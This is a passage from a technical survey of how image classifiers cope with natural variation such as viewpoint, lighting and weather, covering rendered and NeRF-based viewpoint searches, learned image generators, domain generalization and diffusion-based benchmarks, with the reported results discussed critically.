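One source of image pairs is a 3D model in a graphics engine. A designer describes an object's surface as a mesh of small triangles and covers it with texture, and the engine can render it from any position under any light. For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 such models and kept the 30 best, mostly vehicles and street furniture. To check their realism, they rendered the objects from ordinary angles and gave the images to Google's Inception-v3 classifier, which labelled 83% of them correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs.

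A neural radiance field, or NeRF, replaces the designer's model with a network fitted to photographs of a real object. The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To compute a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours along it:

pixel colour = T₁·α₁·c₁ + T₂·α₂·c₂ + …

Here cᵢ is the colour at the i-th point on the ray, αᵢ is the share of light that the material there blocks, and Tᵢ is the share that gets through everything in front of that point. If a ray crosses a thin veil that blocks a quarter of the light and then hits an opaque red surface, the pixel takes a quarter of its colour from the veil and three quarters from the surface. Training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match the photographs. The photographs must include the back of the object, but the object doesn't have to be modelled by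 hand.

A less demanding method starts from a single photograph and the distance to each pixel. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) presents 20 kinds of change, 17 of which use 3D information. Its fog follows the formula from the previous section, but uses each pixel's actual distance. With a fog density β of 0.02 per metre, a sign 20 metres away keeps 67% of its light and a lorry at 100 metres keeps 14%. For defocus, the program cuts the picture into layers by distance, blurs each layer according to its distance from the plane of focus, and recombines the layers.

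Motion blur is harder to simulate because the program has to turn the pixels into a cloud of points in space, move a virtual camera through it and combine the views, so that near objects smear more than distant ones. As the camera moves, gaps open up behind objects, and a second program fills them with plausible content. This may be adequate for the short movement of a camera during an exposure, but the second program would have to invent almost all of a view from behind an object. Kar and colleagues use a full 3D mesh of the scene for new lights, larger changes of view and objects that block each other.

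ImageNet photographs don't record distances, so Kar and colleagues estimated them with another network, MiDaS. The method can therefore be used on most collections of photographs, though errors in the estimated depth make the fog less accurate. They also tuned the severities of changes such as motion blur so that each level altered the pictures as much as its ImageNet-C counterpart, according to a standard measure of image similarity.

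### Searching for harmful viewpoints

Alcorn and colleagues began the search for poses that make classifiers fail. They placed each of their 30 objects at random positions in front of the camera, turned it to random angles, and classified the resulting images with Inception-v3. The network labelled the median object correctly in 3.09% of the poses. Turning an object about 8 to 10 degrees around a single axis, from a pose that the network had recognised, could be enough to cause an error. ResNet-50 also misclassified 99.4% of a sample of poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence.

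The 3.09% figure is an unusual average because it gives an upside-down bus as much weight as an upright one. Alcorn and colleagues themselves call classifying arbitrary poses an ill-posed task. The small rotations that caused errors are more relevant to a car maker.

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, extended the search to real objects and made it more systematic. They describe a viewpoint v by six numbers, three for the rotation of the camera and three for its position. They look for a distribution p of viewpoints, not a single bad one, and choose it to maximise

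E[ ℓ(f(R(s, v)), y) ] + λ·H(p), over v drawn from p

The first term is the classifier's average loss. The second is a weight λ times the entropy H, which grows as the distribution p spreads out. Without this second term, the best choice of p would shrink towards the single worst viewpoint. A region of failures is better evidence of a weakness in the classifier, because nobody can hold a camera at exactly one angle, and a failure at one angle might come from a flaw in the rendering.

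The search has five steps:

1. Fit a radiance field to about 100 pictures of the object.
2. Start with a bell curve over the six numbers, squeezed so that no viewpoint falls outside the allowed range.
3. Draw 50 viewpoints from the curve, render the object from each, and record the classifier's loss.
4. Move the centre of the curve towards the viewpoints with high loss, and adjust its width.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 100 rounds.

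In step 4, the program multiplies each viewpoint's distance from the centre by its loss and averages the results, so the viewpoints with the highest loss get the most weight. This calculation needs only the classifier's outputs, whereas computing exact gradients through the renderer would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for a 400 by 400 pixel image.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic objects with two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Each classifier misclassified about 20% of the pictures used to fit the radiance fields. The table gives the percentage of pictures misclassified in the search.

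| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, within the allowed range | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| Drawn from the harmful distribution | 88.8 | 82.1 |
| Centre of the harmful distribution | 98 | 92 |
| The same centre, without the radiance field | 91 | 88 |

The last row uses pictures of the object itself instead of the radiance field's reconstruction. Most of the failures remain, so flaws in the reconstruction explain only a small part of them. The first row approximates average robustness and the third approximates worst-case robustness. They differ by more than 40 percentage points for both networks.

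For a physical test, Dong and colleagues photographed eight real objects with a phone, ran the search against ResNet-50, and then filmed each object from near the viewpoint the search had found. The network misclassified between 81% and 100% of the frames for seven of the objects, including a school bus and a keyboard. It made no errors on the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

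Dong and colleagues then rendered 10,000 pictures from the harmful viewpoint distributions as a benchmark, ImageNet-V. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested got 70 to 80% right from natural viewpoints, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large transformer pretrained to fill in missing parts of pictures. Dong and colleagues had chosen the viewpoints for their effect on ResNet-50, so the results show that the same viewpoints cause errors in very different networks, but they don't estimate accuracy under ordinary changes of viewpoint.

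### Training on what the search finds

Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on poses that it had misclassified. Its error rate on random poses of the 30 training objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but it was still 89.2% on seven new objects from the same classes. The network had learned to recognize the training objects from odd angles, but this did not generalize to other vehicles.

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, got much better results on new objects. Their method alternates between a search for harmful viewpoints and training on them:

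minimise over classifiers f: the sum over objects of max over p of [ average loss under p + λ·H(p) ]

Ruan and colleagues find the inner maximum with a modified ViewFool search. An object can have several separate regions of bad viewpoints, and a single bell curve covers only one of them, so they use a mixture of 15 curves. They also use a faster kind of radiance field. After a full search at the start, they update the viewpoints of only one object per class in each round of training. Models fail on similar objects from similar angles (four different sofas had nearly the same bad regions), so about half the time they show each object from the viewpoints found for another object in its class. This keeps the training views varied.

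They built a dataset of 1,000 synthetic objects, ten for each of 100 ImageNet classes, and trained networks on pictures of 900 of them, mixed with ordinary photographs. The table shows the percentage of pictures from harmful viewpoints that the networks classified correctly after this training.

| Training data | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 9.0 | 29.1 |
| Photographs and common viewpoints | 19.3 | 46.5 |
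| Photographs and random viewpoints | 33.5 | 67.3 |
| Photographs and harmful viewpoints | 59.6 | 83.1 |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs changed by less than half a point. Random viewpoints alone, which need no search, produced about half of the gain for ResNet-50 and 70% of it for ViT-B/16.

The gains on photographs of real objects were much smaller. On Objectron, a set of videos of everyday objects, the accuracy of ResNet-50 rose from 81.4% to 86.9% for cameras but only from 76.3% to 76.7% for shoes. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, it rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. One plausible reason is that real photographs contain few of the extreme views on which the training helps most. Another is that part of what the network learned applies only to rendered objects. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case a gain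 of 50 points on rendered views is a poor predictor of the gain on photographs.

In the extended version, Ruan and colleagues apply the smoothing guarantee from the previous section to viewpoints by adding the random noise to the camera's position and angles. Changes to these parameters add exactly, so the interpolation problem of image rotation doesn't arise. But the method needs a radiance field of the object, which a car approaching an unfamiliar sign doesn't have. The guarantee can therefore help compare models before use, but it can't protect an individual prediction on the road.

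### Varying one factor at a time

A renderer can also change one factor while holding everything else fixed, which shows which kinds of change reduce accuracy. In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) made more than 7 million images of objects from 54 categories on photographic backgrounds. They adapted 11 pretrained models to these categories, either training only a final linear layer or fine-tuning the whole network. They measured how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on new objects when one factor changed from its usual value.

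| Factor varied | Loss, final layer trained | Loss, whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Colour of the light | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how well pixel operations can imitate each factor. Shifting an image or tinting its colours approximates a change in position or light colour, and developers routinely do both during training, but no pixel operation can turn a chair around. If this is right, the pixel formulas in the previous section cover the changes that models already handle but not rotation, which reduces their accuracy most.

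The result for light is narrow because changing the light's tint casts no new shadows. Alcorn and colleagues varied the brightness of their lights and found that accuracy changed by only about 2 points, but accuracy was near 3% in every condition, so it could not have fallen much further. Neither experiment shows that models can handle a low sun or a hard shadow across a sign.

Ibrahim and colleagues also measured how much variety in the training images would close the gaps. Even when half of the training images of every object showed unusual values, large gaps remained for pose and size. Varying only some classes in training helped other classes only if they were very similar to the varied ones.

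More training data helps networks recognize objects in unusual poses. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks on 27,540 rendered pictures of 17 objects. Accuracy was on average 29.5 percentage points lower for unusual poses than for upright ones, but only 14.5 points lower for the best network, which had trained on 300 million images. All the networks did worst on objects rotated 90 degrees out of the picture plane.

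### Segmentation and rotation in newer models

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) tested segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which object, rather than classification. It used real photographs of objects in 15 categories, taken from angles up to 90 degrees apart, and seven pretrained networks with no further training. Each network turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers. A memory stores the lists and their correct labels for some camera angles, and each patch of a new view takes its label from the most similar stored lists.

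The score is the overlap between the predicted and correct areas, divided by their combined area. DINOv3 scored highest, with 0.81 when the memory held views every 30 degrees and 0.77 when it held only the view at 0 degrees. TIPS, a network trained on images with text, fell from 0.67 to 0.46. For all seven networks, scores fell most steeply with the first small changes of angle and more slowly after that. Testing only extreme viewpoints would miss this early loss, which matters more in practice because small changes are far more common.

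*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether vision-language models can tell how an object has turned. The benchmark uses photographs of products on a turntable, taken every 5 degrees, and 12 models were given pairs of these views. The models averaged 87.8% accuracy when asked whether the object had rotated at all, but only 40.5% when asked whether the rotation was small, medium or large. On the second question, guessing gives 33.3%, people scored 88.9%, and GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested though no longer OpenAI's newest, scored 53.1%.

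When Wang and colleagues asked for the exact angle of rotation, three models that they examined closely answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees in at least 91.8% of cases. The pattern remained when they removed the pictures, so it comes largely from how the models process text. The models still contain some of the missing information, because a simple linear classifier applied to their internal representations estimated the rough size of the rotation more accurately than their answers did. Giving such estimates to three models as text raised their average score over the benchmark's eight tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points.

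These results matter for tasks in which the answer should change with the pose, such as judging which way a parked car is facing. They don't measure how robust the label is, because a classifier that ignored rotation completely would give the same label at every angle and fail this benchmark.

### Views that do not show what the object is

Defining the relation on the scene guarantees that both pictures show the same object, but not that O(x') = O(x), because the oracle receives only the picture. Abbas and Deny describe a hammerhead shark seen from an angle that hides its head. Their best network classified it as another kind of shark, and they say a person would certainly make the same mistake. The object is still a hammerhead, but the correct label of the picture is at best "shark", and if the list of labels has no such entry, the oracle should return ⊥. A test that takes its labels from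 the 3D model counts the network's answer as an error.

Uninformative viewpoints are a bigger problem for a search than for random sampling. Random sampling includes a few of them, which lower the score slightly. A search for high loss moves towards them, because a classifier is likely to fail on a picture that hides the object's identity.

Researchers deal with such views in different ways. Dong and colleagues limited the angles and distances in advance so that people could still recognise the objects. They set these limits by judgement and describe the resulting pictures as easy to recognise, but didn't test this with a panel of people. Abbas and Deny kept all the angles and inspected the errors afterwards. Wang and colleagues faced a different ambiguity and removed 27 of their 100 objects because symmetry made the orientation unclear. For example, nobody can tell how far a plain round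 vase has turned. None of these methods checks each picture with people, who can also fail to recognise objects in unusual poses.

### Plain backgrounds

Many of the objects are rendered against a plain background, which is white in every ImageNet-V picture and grey-brown in those of Alcorn and colleagues. Critics can object that no camera will ever take such a picture, so a model's failure might be due to the background rather than the viewpoint.

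Both groups chose plain backgrounds to isolate one factor. A classifier can sometimes name an object from its surroundings alone, so it could label an upside-down bus correctly because of the street behind it, even if it no longer recognises the bus. The results of Ibrahim and colleagues support this choice, since changing only the background lowered the models' scores by more than 20 points. Abbas and Deny found that an upright natural background helped their weaker networks, while the best ones did better on unusual poses without it. With a realistic background, the score would therefore mix the effect of the background with that of the factor being tested, in proportions that differ from model to model.

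The plain background also can't explain most of the failures, because the same networks did well when objects were shown against it from ordinary angles. But isolating a factor doesn't show how often it causes errors in real use. When Abbas and Deny tested their 38 networks on videos filmed by people walking around real objects, accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories. People who walk around a bench don't see it from below, so these videos probably contain few of the worst views. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues photographed a chair, a keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light in their normal surroundings, and for each object they found viewpoints that fooled ResNet-50. This shows that such views exist outside the renderer, but four objects are too few to tell how often a driver would encounter one.

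## Learning the changes from photographs

Pixel formulas and renderers both struggle to reproduce a snowy street. A formula can scatter white flakes over a picture, but real snow also settles on signs, covers road markings and changes the colour of the light. A renderer could reproduce these effects, but only after someone had modelled the street, the clouds and the way snow clings to a metal edge. Photographs already record these effects, and there are plenty of both sunny and snowy scenes. Researchers can therefore train a second neural network, called a generator, to imitate the difference between sunny and snowy photographs, and use it as the transformation G.

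The drawback is that nobody specifies how the generator changes a picture. A rotation formula only moves pixels, but a generator draws a new picture and could draw a different sign. This matters less in training, where a few bad pictures do little harm and accuracy on real photographs shows whether the method worked. In a test, every bad picture can count as an error by the model.

### Unpaired photographs

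Robey and colleagues start from two collections of photographs, A and B, such as traffic signs in sunshine and traffic signs in snow. The photographs need no labels, and the two collections need not show the same signs. Training adjusts G so that, when x is a random picture from A and δ is random, the distribution of G(x, δ) is as close as possible to the distribution of B.

A generator could achieve this by ignoring x and drawing snowy signs at random. To prevent that, Robey and colleagues use an existing image-translation network, MUNIT, which separates the content of a picture from its conditions:

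1. An encoder turns a picture into two lists of numbers, a content code and a condition code.
2. A decoder rebuilds the picture from the two codes, and training penalises any difference from the original.
3. To add snow, the program keeps the content code of the sunny picture, draws a new condition code at random, and passes both to the decoder for snowy pictures.
4. A further network, the discriminator, learns to tell the results from real snowy photographs, and the generator learns to fool it.

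The random condition code is the nuisance parameter δ. The network has no labels for what belongs in each code, but it learns to put roughly what the two collections have in common in the content code and the rest in the condition code.

δ consists of eight numbers for ImageNet photographs and two for small pictures of digits. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows the effect of stepping through a grid of values for a single picture. One generator produces a range of background colours, and another produces a range of brightness levels. A tester can search through all the values of δ, but because the numbers have no units, the tester can't tell from them how many centimetres of snow a model tolerates.

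### Training on the generated pictures

Once G is fixed, Robey and colleagues train a classifier on original and generated pictures together, giving each generated picture the label of its original. They compare three algorithms, each with a setting k:

- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws k random values of δ for each picture and trains on all the results.
- Model-based robust training (MRT) also draws k times, but trains only on the draw with the highest loss.
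- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) moves δ in k steps in the direction that increases the loss, and trains on the final result.

MDA is designed to lower the average loss, and the other two methods are designed to lower the worst-case loss. MRT is milder than a true worst-case method because it adds up the loss over a whole batch of pictures before comparing the draws. It then keeps the worst of k batches rather than the worst δ for each picture, and the totals for large batches probably differ little. This may be why MRT and MDA gave similar results in most of the experiments.

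Random sampling usually matched or beat gradient search, as it did in the search for bad rotations. On photographs of house numbers with varying brightness, the accuracy of MRT rose from 81.2% with one random draw to 83.2% with 20. The accuracy of MAT fell from 81.9% with one gradient step to 75.6% with five.

### Results on signs, objects and house numbers

One experiment tests whether learning from light snow helps a model classify traffic signs in heavy snow. It uses CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign pictures with weather at levels from 0 (none) to 5. The generator learned from unlabelled pictures at levels 0 and 2, and the classifier then trained with MRT on labelled pictures at level 0. The comparison models had the advantage of training on labelled pictures from both levels. The table gives the percentage of signs that each model classified correctly at level 5.

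| Condition | Ordinary training | Norm-ball training | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
| Haze | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| Loss of colour | 78.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 |
| Rain | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 |

At level 3, the gains over ordinary training were much smaller for snow (1.5 points) and loss of colour (2.6 points), but about the same for rain and larger for haze.

In a larger test, Robey and colleagues used only ten ImageNet classes to train generators that turn photographs into their ImageNet-C versions. They then trained classifiers with MDA on 50 other classes and compared this method with AugMix, which mixes several chains of ordinary image edits.

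| Corruption | Ordinary training | AugMix | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9 | 1.1 | 31.1 |
| Contrast | 41.1 | 0.7 | 50.0 |
| Brightness | 26.9 | 0.6 | 53.0 |
| Fog | 8.7 | 29.1 | 24.6 |
| Frost | 16.3 | 29.5 | 36.0 |

The largest gain in accuracy over ordinary training is 26 points, for brightness, though Robey and colleagues describe the gains as up to 30 points. The AugMix scores near 1% are below the 2% expected from guessing among 50 classes, so something probably went wrong in those runs, and they are poor evidence about AugMix.

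Both experiments used synthetic weather. ImageNet-C was made by applying formulas to pixels, and CURE-TSR shows the same picture at every snow level, which a camera could not capture. The generators were therefore trained to imitate software, although the reason for learning G is that real weather has no formula.

The experiments on house numbers and German traffic signs are better evidence, because Robey and colleagues sorted real photographs by brightness and contrast. In these experiments, the generator was trained on unlabelled photographs of the target condition. On the shift from dark to bright house numbers, accuracy was 30.5% with ordinary training and 70.9% with MRT. On the same shift for signs, accuracy was 40.3% with ordinary training, 50.4% with MRT and 64.8% with MAT. A method designed for this situation, which aligns the classifier's internal features across the two sets of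 photographs, scored 60.1% on the house numbers but only 27.6% on the signs.

Generators can also be chained. With one generator for brightness and another for contrast, the combined transformation is

G(x, δ) = G₁(G₂(x, δ), δ)

This training used no photographs with both changes. The classifier's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.2% on house numbers that were brighter and had more contrast than the training pictures. On ImageNet pictures, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 49.9% with more brightness and less contrast, but only from 53.3% to 58.3% with added brightness and snow.

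A generator trained on one dataset can be useful on another. Robey and colleagues give the example of learning the difference between day and night from European street signs and applying it to American signs, for which no night photographs exist. In their experiments, a brightness generator trained on German signs raised accuracy on CURE-TSR from 47.6% to 73.0%, and a snow generator trained on ImageNet pictures raised it from 52.0% to 62.2%. This is more practical than collecting and labelling photographs of every sign in every condition.

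### The same answer in every hospital

Training on generated pictures encourages a classifier to give the same answer under all conditions but doesn't require it. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* makes this a requirement. The training pictures come from several sources, such as hospitals, and the test pictures come from a source that the model has never seen. With e for the source, the problem is to

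minimise E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] subject to f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for almost every x and every source e

No training procedure can enforce this exactly on a neural network, so the method allows a small amount of disagreement. Let D(f) be the average distance between the class probabilities that f gives for a picture and for its generated version, and let γ be the permitted distance. The program then alternates between two steps:

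1. It adjusts the classifier to reduce loss + λ·D(f).
2. It replaces λ by max(0, λ + η(D(f) − γ)), where η is a small step size.

If γ = 0.025 and the measured distance is 0.1, the weight λ grows at every step, which increases the penalty on disagreement. Once the distance falls below 0.025, λ shrinks, possibly to zero. The developer therefore chooses how much disagreement to permit instead of guessing a penalty weight.

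The table compares the method's accuracy with that of ordinary training and of the best alternative in the paper.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best alternative | Constrained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells from different hospitals | 73.3 | 62.1 | 94.8 |
| Land use in aerial photographs | 51.3 | 51.1 | 52.3 |
| Coloured digits | 36.7 | 40.7 | 68.5 |
| Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 83.0 | 83.7 | 85.6 |

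The gain seems to be larger when the sources differ in ways that an image-translation network can imitate. Hospitals differ mainly in stain and brightness, which the generator varied well. On the last dataset, the method did better than all the alternatives on sketches (85.2% against at most 78.6%), but on paintings it did worse than ordinary training (80.6% against 83.2%).

The coloured digits violate the method's assumption of covariate shift, because the link between colour and label differs between sources. The method still worked, because the generator turned a red 5 into a green one and the constraint then made colour useless as a clue. Label noise limits accuracy on this dataset to 75%. Accuracy was 58.1% with a fixed penalty weight instead of the adjustable λ, and 48.3% with plain training on the generated pictures. The constraint therefore contributed about 20 of the 32 points gained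 over ordinary training.

### Matched pairs

Wong and Kolter learn from pairs of pictures (x, x̃), where x̃ shows the same scene as x after a change. Such pairs are harder to collect than two loose piles of photographs, but each one shows directly what the change does to a given picture. The method, a conditional variational autoencoder, trains three networks together:

- The encoder sees both pictures and describes the change by a short code z, with some uncertainty.
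- The prior network sees only x and predicts which codes are plausible, as a bell curve with centre μ(x) and width σ(x).
- The decoder g receives x and z and tries to reproduce x̃.

Training rewards accurate reproduction and penalises any difference between the encoder's description and the prior network's prediction. The penalty keeps the encoder from using codes that the prior network considers implausible. After training, the encoder is no longer necessary, and the transformation set is

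S(x) = { g(z, x) : z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u, ‖u‖ ≤ ε }

This is again a norm ball, but in the space of codes instead of pixels, so the standard tools for norm balls, including gradient search and random smoothing, work on u almost without modification. A small step in u can change the lighting of a whole room. Wong and Kolter choose the smallest radius ε that covers the encoder's codes for all the pairs in a held-out set.

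They also propose two tests of a learned set. The set should contain a close approximation of the real changed picture x̃ (the necessary subset property), and x̃ should be likely under random draws from the set (sufficient likelihood). A developer can run both tests on pairs that the generator has not seen. For rotated, resized and shifted digits, where the true set is known, a generator trained on one changed copy per digit came as close to the real changes as one that saw fresh copies throughout training. So one changed copy of each picture can be enough for simple changes, at least with tens of thousands of pictures.

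### What the theorems bound

Both theorems start from the average squared error e with which the decoder reproduces x̃ when it uses the encoder's codes. Take a ball around the centre of the encoder's bell curve that holds a share 1 − α of its probability. Some code in the ball must have an error of at most

e / (1 − α)

because if every code in the ball had a larger error, the average over all codes would exceed e. With 1 − α = 0.9, the best code in the ball is at most 11% worse than the average. The encoder's ball isn't the one that defines S(x), but the training penalty keeps the two close together. If r is the radius of the encoder's ball and K₁, K₂ and so on measure the mismatch in each dimension of the code, then a radius of

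ε = B·r + √(K₁ + K₂ + …)

is enough for S(x) to include that code, where B is a constant that approaches 1 as the mismatch disappears. A well-trained generator therefore has the necessary subset property.

The theorem on likelihood bounds the average error over random draws from S(x) by H·e/(1 − α). This bound is much looser because the factor H grows exponentially with the mismatch. The two results bound the smallest and the average distance from members of S(x) to the real changed picture, but not the largest distance.

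### A thousand scenes under 25 lights

Wong and Kolter used lighting as an example of a change with no usable formula. Their data came from a collection of about 1,000 real scenes, each photographed under 25 different lights. None of these lights is the normal one, so they trained the generator on random pairs of photographs of the same scene. The task was to label each pixel by material, such as fabric, plastic or paper, in 30 scenes that were not used to train the generator.

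The table gives the percentage of pixels the networks marked correctly. The photographs are real, and the other columns use the worst lighting a gradient search found within a given radius. A radius of 7.35 covers half the real lightings in the held-out scenes, and 17 covers all of them.

| Training | Real photographs | Worst case, radius 7.35 | Worst case, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
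| Photographs under all the lights | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Random generated lighting | 41.5 | 35.5 | 24.7 |
| Worst generated lighting | 41.7 | 39.4 | 35.4 |

Training on the worst generated lighting raised robust accuracy at the largest radius from 27.1% to 35.4%, but a network trained directly on the real photographs scored 3.5 points higher on other real photographs. The method therefore helps against an opponent who controls the lighting, or in a building where a mistake under one bad light could do serious harm. A developer who wants good average accuracy and already has labelled photographs under many lights is better off training on those.

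The trade-off was better in an experiment on small colour images with 12 ImageNet-C corruptions at their highest severity. At a radius covering half of the corrupted pictures, training on the worst generated corruptions gave a robust accuracy of 66.1%, compared with 37.2% for training directly on the corrupted pictures. It also gave higher accuracy on three kinds of corruption that neither network was trained on, 89.9% compared with 85.0%.

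Wong and Kolter also certified some of their networks by adding random noise to u, using the same smoothing argument as for rotation. For the lighting task, they could guarantee a correct answer for 12.4% of pixels at radius 7.35. For the corruptions, they could guarantee a correct answer for 39.4% of pictures at the radius that covers half of the corruptions, and for none at the radius that covers three quarters.

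Adding noise to codes avoids the interpolation errors that complicate rotation, but the guarantee covers only pictures that the generator makes from x. A real photograph under a new light only resembles one of these. The smoothed network also needs x to generate its noisy copies, and x is not available when a camera in a dark room has taken only the dark picture.

### When the generator changes the object

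The work described so far assumes that G(x, δ) has the same label as x. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* states this as an assumption, and Robey and colleagues rely on the content code to ensure it. Wong and Kolter's tests don't check whether the label stays the same. A set of every possible image passes their necessary subset test perfectly because it includes all the real changes, even though it also includes pictures of every other object.

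The likelihood test would reject that set because real changes would be very rare in it. But a generator can do well on average and still be badly wrong for a few codes. Wong and Kolter construct an example in which the error is zero except in a narrow spike of height a and width 2/a². If a is 100, the largest error is 100 while the average is below 0.01. Such a generator satisfies both theorems. Random draws would almost never hit the spike, but a search for high loss moves towards codes that change the object, just as it moves towards uninformative viewpoints.

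A generator trained perfectly on unpaired photographs can still change labels. Suppose half of the sunny pictures show stop signs but 70% of the snowy ones do, perhaps because more of the snowy ones were taken in town. If the generator turns the sunny pictures into snowy ones that match the snowy collection exactly, 70% of the generated pictures show stop signs, so at least 20% of them must be stop signs made from something else. MUNIT's content code discourages such changes, but its discriminator encourages them, and nothing in the training determines which effect is stronger. Matched pairs avoid this problem because both pictures show the same object.

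Wong and Kolter reply that a large error isn't necessarily a fault. Two rotated versions of the same digit can differ in most of their pixels, so a limit on pixel distance would exclude legitimate changes. They also argue that, for security, a set that is too large is better than one that is too small. This is reasonable for a cautious defender, but a larger set makes the scores harder to interpret. At the largest radius in the lighting study, the search began to produce dark shadows that hid parts of the scene. Nobody can tell fabric from plastic in a black patch, so the oracle should return ⊥ there. Some of the 64.6% of pixels that the best network got wrong may have had no correct label.

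When the generator is used for training, results on real photographs are better evidence that it usually preserves the label. If it often changed the digits, a classifier trained on its pictures should do worse on real house numbers, but accuracy more than doubled. Robey and colleagues also saved a generator at eight points during its training and trained a classifier with each version. The earliest version produced only noise, and its classifier was no better than an ordinary one. Accuracy on real photographs rose with each later version. A developer can therefore detect a bad generator by its effect on the classifier. This works for faults common enough to affect training, but Robey and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee against rare ones.

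### Compared with plain augmentation

Training a generator takes time and data, so it should do better than the image edits developers already use. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres (2024), in *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift*, compared the two on pictures of house numbers. With each method, they trained a small network five times on dark pictures and tested it on much brighter ones.

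| Training | Accuracy on bright pictures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.3 |
| Norm-ball training | 50.7 |
| Random brightness edits | 77.7 |
| MDA | 78.4 |
| MRT | 79.8 |
| MAT | 80.3 |
| AugMix | 82.6 |

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that neither learned nor plain transformations were clearly better. The one advantage of the learned ones was that the networks' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 5.5 points for MAT, 7.8 for AugMix and 19.0 for random brightness edits.

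The comparison favours the plain edits, because the bright test pictures came from the same brightness function that the plain methods used in training. Brightness also has a simple formula, so a generator could add little. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* compared the two approaches on the cells from different hospitals, where the variation was real and had no formula. With the rest of the method unchanged, the learned generator gave higher accuracy than any of five sets of standard edits, although those also did well. The two studies suggest trying plain edits first and training a generator when plain edits can't imitate the real change.

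### Diffusion models

The generators of 2020 and 2021 needed a collection of photographs for every condition. Diffusion models have largely removed this need. They turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a text description. Because they were trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures from the web, a developer can ask for snow, smog or a sandstorm by name. Engineers already test driving systems on generated weather.

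A text prompt only switches a condition on or off, however. Adding "in snow" to the description can also change the shape and position of the object. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, solved this with sliders. A slider is a small set of adjustments to the model's internal numbers θ, which a scale s makes stronger or weaker:

θ' = θ + s·θ_slider

Training adjusts θ_slider to move the output from a plain picture of, say, a bench towards one of a bench in heavy snow. The scale s then acts as δ. The program leaves the slider off for the first quarter of the steps, when the picture's layout forms, so the bench mostly keeps its shape while snow builds up on it.

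Dünkel and colleagues trained a separate slider for each combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, six of which were weather and eight were styles such as cartoon or tattoo. They generated about 192,000 pictures and tested more than 40 classifiers. Because the sliders were graded, they could record the scale at which a model first failed on a picture. Under snow, failures built up gradually, while under the cartoon style many came at about the same scale. The models' ranking sometimes changed as the scale increased. For the painting style, a standard vision transformer lost the least accuracy at low scales but did worse than its competitors at high ones. Averaging over all scales would hide this change.

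Pushing a slider too far destroys the object, and Dünkel and colleagues call the resulting pictures out-of-class. They labelled a set of generated pictures by hand and used it to compare automatic filters. The usual filter uses CLIP to check whether the picture still matches the class name. It removed 90% of the out-of-class pictures, but also 36% of the good ones. Their own filter also compares the features of the changed picture with those of the original. It removed 88% of the out-of-class pictures and 12% of the good ones.

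The good pictures that a filter removes tend to be the hard ones. A network used as a filter rejects pictures that are difficult for networks, so the models under test look more robust than they are. The measured loss of accuracy was clearly smaller with the CLIP filter than on the hand-labelled pictures.

A user study found that 1% of the pictures in the finished benchmark were still out-of-class. Errors at this rate change average accuracy by at most about one percentage point, but they affect a worst-case search more. If each generated version had an independent 1% chance of being out-of-class, a search through 100 versions of a picture would have a 63% chance of including at least one out-of-class version.

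To compare their generated weather with real weather, Dünkel and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a set of real photographs with labels for individual conditions, and tested it on real and generated snow, rain and fog. Accuracy on the generated pictures stayed near 95% up to a scale of 1.5 and then declined, fastest for fog. Even at the highest scale, it remained above the accuracy on the real photographs. They attribute the difference to other properties of the real photographs, such as noise and image quality. The comparison doesn't rule out that the generated weather is also easier to classify than real weather.

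### From editing a picture to generating a new one

In the newest work, the original photograph plays almost no part. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, keep only its label, at least when they test classifiers. They begin with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and repeat the following steps up to three times:

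1. A language model proposes edits that add another object, an adjective or a new background, but keep the dragonfly.
2. A filter discards captions that a second language model finds too improbable as English.
3. A diffusion model draws one picture for each remaining caption.
4. An object detector discards pictures in which it finds no dragonfly.
5. A ResNet-50 classifies the rest, and the caption with the highest loss goes into the next round.

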